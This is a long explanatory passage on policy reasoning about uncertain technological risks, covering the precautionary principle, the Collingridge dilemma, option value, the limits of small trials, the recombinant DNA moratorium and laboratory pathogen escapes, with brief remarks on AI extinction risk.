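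Nobody can list every possible harm, but a rough list is easier to make. "People use AI to cause harm" and "an AI system escapes human control" probably cover many of the disasters that nobody has described. But these categories are too broad for an insurer to estimate what a disaster would cost, or for an engineer to decide which barrier to build.

### Can an unlisted harm affect a decision?

One objection is that a harm nobody can describe cannot guide action. The alternative might also have terrible unforeseen consequences, so a government that blocked a technology because of unlisted harms could block the alternative for the same reason. This generalizes Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that guesses about extinction are too unreliable to justify restrictions.

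In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson examine how to reason when some possibilities have not occurred to us, which they call limited awareness. Nobody can take account of a specific possibility that has never occurred to them, but people do seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A cook who has made the same soup a hundred times can expect fewer surprises than one trying an unfamiliar mushroom.

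A risk register can include a catch-all category for unlisted dangers. Suppose a town is choosing between a familiar system for storing electricity and a new one. Based on the known dangers, the familiar system has a 2% chance of a serious accident and the new one has a 1% chance. If engineers add 2% to both for unlisted dangers, the new system is still safer, at 3% against 4%. If they add 0.5% for the familiar system and 3% for the new one, the familiar system is safer, at 2.5% against 4%.

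Unlisted dangers can change a decision only if there is reason to expect more of them from one option than from another. Sometimes that reason is a known frequency, such as Downing and colleagues' figure for safety problems in newly approved drugs, which lets a doctor expect surprises from a new drug without knowing what they will be. For a technology unlike any other, any allowance for unlisted dangers is a guess, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose the allowance that produces it.

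Discovering a new possibility can also change the estimates for old ones. Under a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, the discovery should leave the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this rule is sometimes wrong. For example, an engineer might think, based on a pressure gauge reading, that a leak probably came from a valve and not from a weld. If she then learns that gauges of this type can stick, which had never occurred to her, she has less reason to blame the valve, even though she has discovered no new cause of leaks. Officials who add an entry to a risk register may likewise need to reconsider the old ones.

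### Preparing without a complete list

A government can also prepare for harms without knowing what will cause them. A hospital's backup generator works whether a storm, a cyber attack or something nobody has thought of cuts off the power. If protection against the listed causes alone justifies the generator's price, protection against the unlisted ones comes at no extra cost.

Officials who compile the British register don't try to include every risk. They choose a representative set and plan for the consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. The guide's examples of this planning include national stockpiles and expert response teams. The country can therefore be fairly well prepared for a danger that is missing from the register, which is the best answer to the complaint that the list is incomplete.

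Planning from a risk register works better the more closely the next disaster resembles one on the list. Before 2020, the UK had stockpiled antiviral drugs for an influenza pandemic, and they were useless against Covid-19. Its masks and gloves were useful against both diseases, but it had too few of the right kinds. Officials have since widened their pandemic planning to cover all five routes by which diseases spread, so it depends less on guessing which disease will come next.

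General preparations are also limited by scale. Stockpiles and response teams help when part of a country is in trouble and the rest can send aid. They help much less if a disaster hits every country at once, and not at all if nobody survives. A government would have to prevent harms that large, which may mean restricting a technology before anyone can say exactly what would go wrong.

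## The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is the rule behind many governments' promises to act against certain dangers before scientists have proved them real. It has many versions, so people who argue about it are often arguing about different rules.

### Threat, evidence and response

A precautionary rule specifies how severe a threat must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and how to respond. One well-known version is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted. Another comes from 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators, and appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission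 intends to apply the principle.

| Version | Threat | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | No stated minimum, but full scientific certainty is unnecessary | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to human health or the environment | No stated minimum, but full proof of cause and effect is unnecessary | Take precautions, and make the proposer bear the burden of proof |
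| European Commission | Harm to health or the environment beyond the level a society has chosen to accept | A scientific evaluation that gives "reasonable grounds for concern" but cannot settle the size of the risk | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion to the chosen level of protection |

Suppose a single laboratory study suggests that a new garden pesticide gives people a mild rash. The Rio rule does not apply, because a mild rash is neither serious nor irreversible. Under the Wingspread statement, any threat to health is enough, so officials should take precautions and the maker should have to prove the pesticide safe. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials would ask scientists to evaluate the study and might then restrict the pesticide, fund more research or do nothing.

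The Commission's version requires the most evidence. *Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty* interprets "reasonable grounds for concern" to mean that the risk must be plausible. Scientists don't have to agree, since the Commission wants officials to consider minority views held by credible people. Nobody has to quantify the risk either. In a 1998 ruling on Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, appeal judges at the World Trade Organization found that a risk assessment need not be quantitative. They still ruled against the ban because Europe had not based it on an adequate risk assessment.

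### Who has to prove what

The claim that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction is separate from the claim that a technology's proposer must prove it safe. The Rio Declaration contains only the first claim, so a government can still decide that a measure costs too much. The Wingspread statement also places the burden of proof on the proposer.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most for a technology that nobody has used. With no record of use, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither side can prove anything from experience. The result therefore depends entirely on who bears the burden. The technology goes ahead if critics have to prove danger, but stays off the market if its maker has to prove safety.

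European law already puts the burden of proof on companies for drugs, pesticides and food additives, much as it does for foods without a history of use. Officials treat these products as hazardous until the maker shows otherwise. The Commission declines to make this a general rule and would decide case by case whether other producers should bear the burden.

A rule that assigns the burden of proof must also set a standard of proof. By the rule of three, a company that must show that failures are rarer than one in a million needs about three million uses without a failure. It cannot collect them while its product is banned. Drug law avoids this problem by allowing clinical trials, in which a small number of people try the drug under supervision. That works only if a failure during the trial would do only limited harm. No amount of testing could meet the Wingspread group's demand that those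 responsible for an activity vouch for its "harmlessness", if that means no risk at all. The Commission explicitly rejects zero risk as a goal.

### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. The strong form, as he defines it, puts the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some potential risk, so anyone who applied the rule consistently would have to reject every option.

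Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe a case that illustrates the problem, though they see it as good regulation. Producers add nitrites to bacon and ham partly to stop the growth of bacteria that cause botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites can also react in the body to form substances that cause cancer. The strong principle seems to require a ban on nitrites, but it also seems to forbid one, because a ban might bring back botulism.

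American regulators found a better option in 1978, when they ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the formation of cancer-causing substances. The amount of nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its former level, with no loss of protection against botulism. The regulators had to compare both dangers to find this solution. The strong principle would have seemed perfectly clear to someone who thought only about cancer, and Sunstein attributes its appeal to this kind of narrow focus.

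Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form shifts the burden of proof on safety and makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of their products. A company can meet a burden of proof, so the rule need not block everything. This answers the charge of paralysis, but only by treating new products differently from new regulations, which can also do harm. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since the company knows most about its product and will profit from it. The case is weaker when the product would replace something more dangerous, because people will keep using the old product until the company has shown that the new one is safe.

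### Narrower versions of the principle

Other writers have tried to save the principle by limiting when it applies. The proposal to cool the planet with sulphate aerosols is a good test of their versions, because both using the aerosols and not using them look dangerous. Temperatures might jump if countries started releasing them and then suddenly stopped, but warming might become disastrous if they never start.

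In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule would be absurd if people applied it to every decision, since nobody would fly to a job interview when the plane could crash. Gardiner therefore restricts it to decisions that meet three conditions: nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in unacceptable outcomes. He also considers only realistic dangers.

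If countries can keep warming bearable by cutting emissions, Gardiner's conditions are arguably met, and his rule favours not using aerosols. If warming would be catastrophic without aerosols, however, no option guarantees an acceptable outcome, so the rule doesn't apply and a government has no advice in the hardest case. The condition about gains also excludes many promising technologies, because people care a great deal about gains such as a possible cure for cancer. Still, Sunstein himself accepted a similar rule in 2005 for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

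The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed in 2015 that a precaution must pass the same test that officials use to justify it. Suppose the test rules out any action that could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. Releasing aerosols to cool the planet fails, but so does permanently banning them if warming without them could plausibly be catastrophic. The government then has to look for another measure. For example, it could cut emissions and allow only small outdoor experiments, as long as nobody has a plausible account of how those would lead to catastrophe. If several measures pass, Steel prefers the one with the lowest cost.

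Steel's rule is the most direct answer to Sunstein because it never recommends a step that it also rules out. But officials can sometimes change what the rule recommends by changing the standard of evidence. If they required evidence as strong as that for severe warming, some of the more speculative dangers of aerosols would no longer count.

The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four colleagues argued in 2014 that the precautionary principle should apply only to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. They would leave local harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Where a technology risks ruin, they want its proposer to show with near certainty that it is safe, partly because even a small yearly risk of ruin adds up over time.

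Their rule would cover cooling the whole planet, so no government should start without that proof. Greenhouse gas emissions also affect the whole planet and are hard to reverse, and Taleb and several colleagues have argued for cutting them on similar grounds. But if countries could not cut emissions in time, cooling the planet and not cooling it would both carry a risk of ruin, and Sunstein's objection would apply again.

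People who limit the principle to risks of ruin can also disagree about what could cause ruin. Taleb and his colleagues would apply the principle to genetically modified crops, but not to nuclear power on a limited scale. In 2016, a review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than other crops, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. Taleb could reply that a few decades are too short to reveal a rare disaster, though his critics could answer that he and his colleagues still need a plausible reason to expect one.

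### When restraint pays

Sunstein's objection suggests comparing the risks of each option, and a short calculation shows how likely a disaster must be for restraint to pay. Suppose a technology brings a benefit B if it goes well and a harm H if it goes badly, and p is the probability that it goes badly. The average value of going ahead is (1 − p)B − pH, while holding back gains and loses nothing. Restraint therefore pays when

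p > B / (B + H)

The threshold is 50% if the harm would be as large as the benefit, 1% if the harm would be 99 times as large, and about one in a million if it would be a million times as large.

When the harm is moderate, a rough estimate of its probability may be good enough. Suppose experts' guesses range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100. If the harm equals the benefit, they should all favour going ahead. If the harm is a million times the benefit, the break-even probability is 1 in a million, which is within their range, so the decision depends on whose guess the government believes. If the harm is a billion times the benefit, they should all favour restraint. But that agreement is fragile, because someone who guesses 1 in 10 million may have no good reason to reject 1 in 10 billion, which would favour going ahead.

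Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise an extreme version of this reasoning in *Democratising Risk*. Bostrom assigns a 1% chance to a future with 10^54 people, so extinction would mean an average loss of 10^52 lives. By the formula above, a technology that could save a billion lives would not be worth even a 1 in 10^42 chance of extinction, and no experiment or scientific argument could show that anything is that safe.

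Cremer and Kemp connect this problem to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for someone's wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that a person who relied only on expected value would hand over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers assess whether a threat is plausible before giving it much attention. That would rule out the wizard's offer, but people would still disagree about whether borderline threats are plausible.

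The size of the harm also stops mattering if the technology might either cause extinction or prevent it, for example by stopping a pandemic. Extinction is equally bad whether it results from using the technology or from going without it. If nothing else is at stake, restraint is therefore better only if the technology is more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it, and both probabilities may be guesses.

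Ord argues that giving up all further technological progress would eventually leave humanity to die in a natural disaster. This is a reason not to stop forever, but only a weak reason not to pause. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the upper limit on the risk of natural extinction at 1 in 14,000 a year, so the chance of it happening during a ten-year pause is below 0.1%. A pause also delays the benefit instead of losing it, and people may learn something while they wait.

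### Price's low bar

Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He borrows examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas of institutions that already allow for some errors being worse than others. Emergency rooms treat many patients as possible heart attack cases when they are not having one, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm.

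Price applies this to the risk of human extinction from AI, and puts the heavier burden of proof on people who want to set that risk aside. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. AI developers follow a milder form of this reasoning when they add safeguards to a model because they cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

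Price's argument is strongest for cheap responses. Suppose a £10 million study would reveal a flaw in time to prevent a loss of £1 trillion. The study is worth its cost if the chance of such a flaw is above 1 in 100,000. A ban that prevented the same loss but cost £100 billion would be worth it only if the chance were above about 1 in 10. His argument therefore gives good reason to investigate an unlikely catastrophe, but a government needs a stronger case to ban the technology.

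Like Bostrom, Price thinks people have to use even imprecise and disputed probabilities when they cannot avoid a choice. To keep the rule from blocking everything, he would rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. This helps against the wizard, but less with AI, where he says there are major figures on both sides.

### Counting false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen and Tickner examined this claim in a review that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that people had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk was not real.

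Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. In 1971, US officials planned for extra maize planting because they wrongly expected a crop disease to return. In 1976, the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977, it required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which officials wrongly believed caused cancer in humans. In the fourth case, the FDA was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

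About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the others were alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases where critics had considered only part of the danger. A few were trade-offs between risks, as with nitrites.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their sample cannot support such a broad conclusion, because most of the 88 cases came from four publications. The result therefore shows how often a small group of writers was right. Measuring how often precautionary regulations are mistaken would require a representative sample of regulations. Hansen and Tickner also say that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored, but the agency's reports had mostly selected cases of ignored dangers.

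The review's definition of a false alarm keeps the number low because it excludes unsettled cases. Where the evidence did settle whether the risk was real, there were about 29 real risks and four false alarms, so roughly one in eight was a false alarm. The definition also leaves out mistaken fears that never led to regulation. In Britain, fewer parents had their children vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella after a small study suggested a link with autism, which much larger studies failed to find. That scare doesn't count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Such a review also couldn't easily find useful products that companies never developed because they expected regulators to block them.

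Tickner was hardly neutral, since he had taken part in the Wingspread conference. But the review shows that claims of overregulation need checking, because even on a generous reading, critics had called many real dangers false alarms.

A reasonable decision can also produce a false alarm. In January 1976, a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people. Scientists also noted that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, although they had very few past cases to go on.

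President Ford committed $135 million to producing vaccines. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. In purely financial terms, the programme was a defensible gamble, because if the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth its price at any probability of a pandemic above about 3.5%.

The calculation leaves out harm from the vaccine. About 40 million people received it, and doctors later linked it to several hundred cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. One adviser had suggested producing the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Other officials feared they could not distribute it fast enough, since in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. Waiting would have spared almost everyone the side effects in 1976, but many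 people could have died if the virus had spread.

### When the response does the damage

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against a threat will cause harm themselves. They worry particularly about emergency powers, which governments often keep after the emergency has passed. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack also helped justify letting the president alone order the use of nuclear weapons.

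A study of natural disasters found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is some evidence that the powers do harm, but governments may also use more of them when a rescue is already going badly.

The threat of extinction could justify extreme measures, because almost any harm they cause looks small beside it. Bostrom considers how to protect civilisation if a new invention made mass destruction easy. One possibility he describes is for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, so that officials could spot and stop anyone preparing an attack. He says the danger may never arise and acknowledges that such surveillance could be abused. Cremer and Kemp reply that aspiring autocrats could use the idea despite these caveats. They add that powerful states, armed forces and technology companies often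 both control surveillance and create dangerous technologies.

Cremer and Kemp, who do not oppose bans or moratoria, ask why researchers dismiss them as unrealistic while taking worldwide surveillance seriously. They say that a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curbed further research. During the Vietnam War, the United States had tried to disrupt enemy supplies by lengthening the monsoon. Cremer and Kemp also want ordinary citizens to debate and approve major restrictions, because the public would bear both the risk and the burden of preventing it.

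How much a ban restricts people depends on who could build the technology. If building it takes a large factory or a billion-pound computer, inspectors can watch a few organisations and leave everyone else alone. If people could make it at home, enforcing the ban might require much of the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp fear.

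## The Collingridge dilemma and learning from use

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, wrote that people can control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). A government that waits for better evidence may therefore find the technology so well established that changing it is very hard. This problem became known as the Collingridge dilemma, and writers on AI policy discuss a version of it as the "evidence dilemma".

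*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were built and used, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the lead that later came from their fuel. Today people know about these harms, but change is hard because whole cities depend on cars.

### How a technology becomes hard to change

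Collingridge called the later stage "entrenchment". By then, other technologies have adapted to the first one, so changing it means changing them too. His unit at Aston studied this problem in leaded petrol. McEvoy (1979), a doctoral student he supervised, compared the options for removing the lead.

General Motors first tried lead in petrol in 1921 to stop engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Other additives also worked, but according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, the company's researchers believed they could make more money from lead. Carmakers then designed more powerful engines that needed knock-resistant fuel. Refineries added lead instead of buying equipment to make better petrol, and many engines came to rely on lead deposits to protect their valves from wear.

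A ban on leaded gasoline in 1922 would have disrupted one company's plans. By 1970, a ban meant new refinery equipment, redesigned engines and a separate supply of fuel for old cars. Much of the money already spent was also sunk, meaning it could not be recovered. A factory that made lead additives, for example, was worth little for any other purpose, so its owners had good reason to oppose a ban.

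They also influenced the evidence. From the 1930s, Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and the lead industry funded his research. His findings led to a safety limit that was wrong, and Genus and Stirling use the term "Kehoe problem" for a field dominated by a few experts. In 1979 Herbert Needleman began publishing results from children's milk teeth, which showed that the children most exposed to lead had IQ scores four points lower on average. The industry's trade association responded by asking Congress to drop or delay planned legislation, according to Mike Sutton's history of leaded petrol in *Chemistry World*.

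Forecasts can entrench a technology too. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume that demand will grow quickly and build power stations to meet it. Consumers use more because power is plentiful, which makes the forecast look right and justifies more power stations of the same kind.

### Ignorance and lock-in as matters of degree

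Leaded petrol fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first, because people warned about it early. In 1924, workers making the additive died of lead poisoning. At a government conference the next year, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson called lead as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes his prediction that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that people would not notice the poisoning develop. Other critics pointed out that there were alternatives to lead.

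The manufacturer suspended sales for about a year while a committee of experts investigated. The committee examined 252 men over a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, although it warned that longer exposure might be harmful. Officials had a specific and correct warning, but the study was too short to confirm it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues more generally that the dilemma overstates both early ignorance and later lock-in. A new technology often does harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists can work out what a factory's waste will contain and where it will go even if the process is new. But the hardest environmental problems of the past half-century mostly came from newly discovered ways of doing harm. Chlorofluorocarbons had been in use for decades before scientists discovered that they could destroy ozone.

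Regulation of locked-in technologies usually comes late but often still reduces the harm. Estimated US deaths from coal-fired power station pollution fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, after the government tightened its controls. Links between technologies can also speed up a change. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust and needed unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the converters. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

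These successes show that late control is possible, which Collingridge did not deny. He claimed only that it is expensive and slow. Leaded petrol, which stayed in use for a century, supports his claim. Late control also fails if a harm suddenly becomes irreversible before anyone can act.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma's assumptions that a technology moves along a line from research to market and that politicians try to control it from outside. Collingridge was also vague about when "early" ends and "late" begins. Liebert and Schmidt argue that much research now has a practical purpose from the start, so people can debate that purpose before anyone knows the consequences. This is useful when the purpose is itself the danger, as with a weapon, but less useful for side effects, since the purpose of leaded petrol was only to make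 engines run smoothly.

### Choosing mistakes that can be corrected

People who cite the dilemma often leave out Collingridge's answer to it. He thought attempts to predict a new technology's effects were doomed, so he advised people to expect mistakes and choose options that make them easy to correct. In his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply", the mistake does little damage, and they can end that damage quickly and at little expense.

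Learning from use favours technologies with low fixed costs and many small units. Collingridge's warning signs were long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, big irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the space shuttle.

Flexibility usually costs more. Suppose a company can build one large power station for £10 billion, all committed at the start, or a hundred small ones for £120 million each, £12 billion in total, at a rate of ten a year. If the design proves to be a mistake after three years and every station has to close, the company will have lost £3.6 billion on small stations instead of £10 billion on the large one. Choosing small stations therefore costs £2 billion more if the design works and saves £6.4 billion if it fails. They are cheaper on average if the chance of a mistake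 is above 2/(2 + 6.4), or about 24%.

Croy objects that nobody can do this calculation without the kind of prediction that Collingridge ruled out. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they also could not estimate what it would cost to monitor or correct it. Even if mistakes are inevitable, they may not be bad enough to justify paying for flexibility. Croy adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since the effects of an electric car were far easier to predict in 1990 than those of a petrol car were in 1908. He recommends that some, but not all, of the options under development should always be easy to correct.

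Collingridge replied that people can judge a technology's flexibility from the technology itself, without predicting its effects. His warning signs are visible before the technology is first used. They also let people compare a technology that has no record of its own with older ones that proved hard to correct, since it may take as long to build and cost as much to abandon. But the signs indicate how expensive a mistake would be, not how likely it is, so Croy is right that they cannot settle how much to pay for flexibility. They are most useful when the flexible option costs little extra.

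Liebert and Schmidt warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies. His remedy also requires someone to decide what counts as a mistake. Collingridge wanted the affected groups to share power, each with a veto, but Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify these groups or give them real influence.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

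Economists had already shown that people should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step if they expect to learn more later. Arrow and Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did the French economist Claude Henry in a paper published the same year.

Suppose a country is considering a new fuel additive. The additive has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing benefits of £10 billion per decade, and a 20% chance of being harmful and costing £30 billion per decade. Adopting it everywhere at once is therefore worth an average of £2 billion per decade (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), or £4 billion over two decades.

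If the country waits for a decade and learns whether the additive is safe, it can adopt it only if it is. Waiting is then worth nothing in the first decade and 0.8 × 10, or £8 billion, in the second. But the result depends on two conditions, as this comparison shows:

| Choice in the first decade | Average value if the country learns the truth | Average value if it learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere, no way back | £4 billion | £4 billion |
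| Adopt everywhere, can withdraw freely | £10 billion | £4 billion |
| Wait | £8 billion | £2 billion |
| Adopt in a tenth of the country, no way back there | £7.6 billion | £2.2 billion |

Waiting is better than full adoption only if the country learns something while it waits and cannot reverse adoption later. If it learns nothing, it loses a decade of average benefits. If it can withdraw the additive freely, it does better to start at once and stop if problems appear.

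The trial is worth slightly less than waiting, because the tenth of the country that takes part is stuck with the additive if it is harmful. But the country learns from waiting only if information comes from elsewhere, such as laboratory studies or another country's experience. If people can learn about the additive only by using it, the trial is worth £7.6 billion and waiting is worth £2 billion.

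Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general formula. In this example, V is the value of using the additive in the second decade, and not using it is worth zero:

option value = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)

E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term, £8 billion, is the value of deciding after learning the truth, and the second, £2 billion, is the value of deciding on the average alone. The option value is the difference, £6 billion. It can never be negative because a decision-maker can always ignore the information. But waiting gives up £2 billion in the first decade, so the net gain over immediate adoption is £4 billion.

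In practice, a technology can usually be withdrawn at some cost, and a delay can mean missing an opportunity, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate change, where a government that waits avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it may be unable to undo. Uncertainty can also have only a modest effect on the decision. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about what the forests were worth mattered considerably more.

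### When small trials fail

A small trial is a good way to learn only if it limits the damage and reveals the danger. Confidence bootstrapping, in which each safe stage of a release justifies a larger one, depends on the same conditions.

A trial can't limit the harm from some failures. A drug trial with 50 volunteers puts 50 people at risk, but the first failure of a dam above a city could kill thousands. Engineers therefore have to rely on calculations, scale models and inspections rather than trial and error.

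A trial can end before a delayed harm appears. From the 1940s, doctors gave the synthetic hormone DES to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971, when the daughters were in their teens and twenties. Use also grows while people wait for the evidence. If a harm takes 20 years to appear and the number of users doubles every five years, there will be 16 times as many users as at the start when the first ones fall ill.

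It must also be possible to stop a trial. In 1935, Australian scientists released a few thousand young cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads failed to control the beetles, but they bred and spread across northern Australia, where their poison kills native predators. Starting with a small release did not help because nobody could reverse it.

Finally, a trial may not show what happens at full scale. An antibiotic can cure every patient in a trial and still lose its effect once millions of people use it, because widespread use favours resistant bacteria. Even if none of the 1,000 people in a trial is harmed, the rule of three implies that the true rate of harm could be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 of ten million users.

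### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Several of these problems seemed to apply at once to recombinant DNA research. Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape, multiply and spread cancer. A single accident might have been impossible to reverse, and cancers could have taken decades to appear.

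In a 1974 letter, Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed a moratorium on two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. About 150 people, most of them scientists, attended the 1975 Asilomar conference, which ended the moratorium.

They agreed to match the precautions to the suspected danger of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier work required sealed cabinets and special ventilation. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would not necessarily cause an outbreak. They put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in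 1976.

NIH researchers then tested some of the fears directly by putting DNA from a virus that easily infects mice into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. Tiny amounts of the virus itself caused infection, but the bacteria carrying its DNA did so rarely or not at all. Infectious disease specialists also concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s researchers could do most experiments under ordinary precautions.

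One reading is that precaution gave scientists time to learn. The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the stricter rules let research continue while scientists investigated the danger. On this reading, the delay had option value because it was short, the feared harm was irreversible, and useful information arrived.

Others think the fear was misplaced. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it. The rules also made some research harder. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to travel to Porton Down, a British centre for research on chemical and biological weapons, to find a secure enough laboratory.

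The lack of accidents in the first few years doesn't show that the experiments were harmless, because good containment might have prevented an epidemic even if they were dangerous. The record became more informative after the NIH relaxed the rules, because any danger that only containment had held back should then have begun to show. The continued lack of accidents, together with the mouse experiments, is good evidence that most of the work was much safer than its critics had feared. But nobody had this evidence in 1974, so it doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake.

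*Social Control of Technological Risks* raises a third possibility, that scientists understood the danger so poorly that their assessments were little more than a ritual, and that they were lucky. This is hard to rule out for the first decisions to proceed, but less convincing for the later ones, which followed direct tests.

The scientists had unusual advantages. They belonged to a small community that depended heavily on public money, so a funding agency could enforce rules on most of them. The rules were also easy to correct. In 1977, Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none, so when the evidence improved, the NIH could loosen its guidelines without waiting for new legislation.

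## Engineered pathogens and germline editing

Recombinant DNA research has a clean record, but that record only partly covers two newer uses of genetics. One is research that makes pathogens, or disease-causing germs, deadlier or more contagious. The other is germline editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. An engineered pathogen could spread around the world within months of a single infection. A harmful edit would at first affect only a few children, and could reach other people only when those children had children of their own.

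### Escapes from laboratories

Pathogens escape from laboratories fairly often. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported leaks that led to outbreaks among the public. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and links about 69% to procedural mistakes by staff. Researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS at work in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic had ended. One of them, a student, passed it to her mother, who died.

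The most serious case is probably the influenza pandemic of 1977. That year a type of flu called H1N1, which had vanished 20 years earlier, spread around the world from China and the Soviet Union. It mainly affected people under about 25, because older people still had some immunity. Flu viruses normally mutate every year, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably been kept frozen since then. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial that went wrong was a more likely cause than a laboratory accident, but under either explanation, scientists trying to study or prevent a disease started the pandemic.

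It is much harder to turn these cases into a rate. Nobody knows how many laboratories work at the second-highest level of security, but *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* estimates that there are several thousand, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008. The count of accidents is also too low, because most lists depend on laboratories reporting their own mistakes. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that no existing list is complete.

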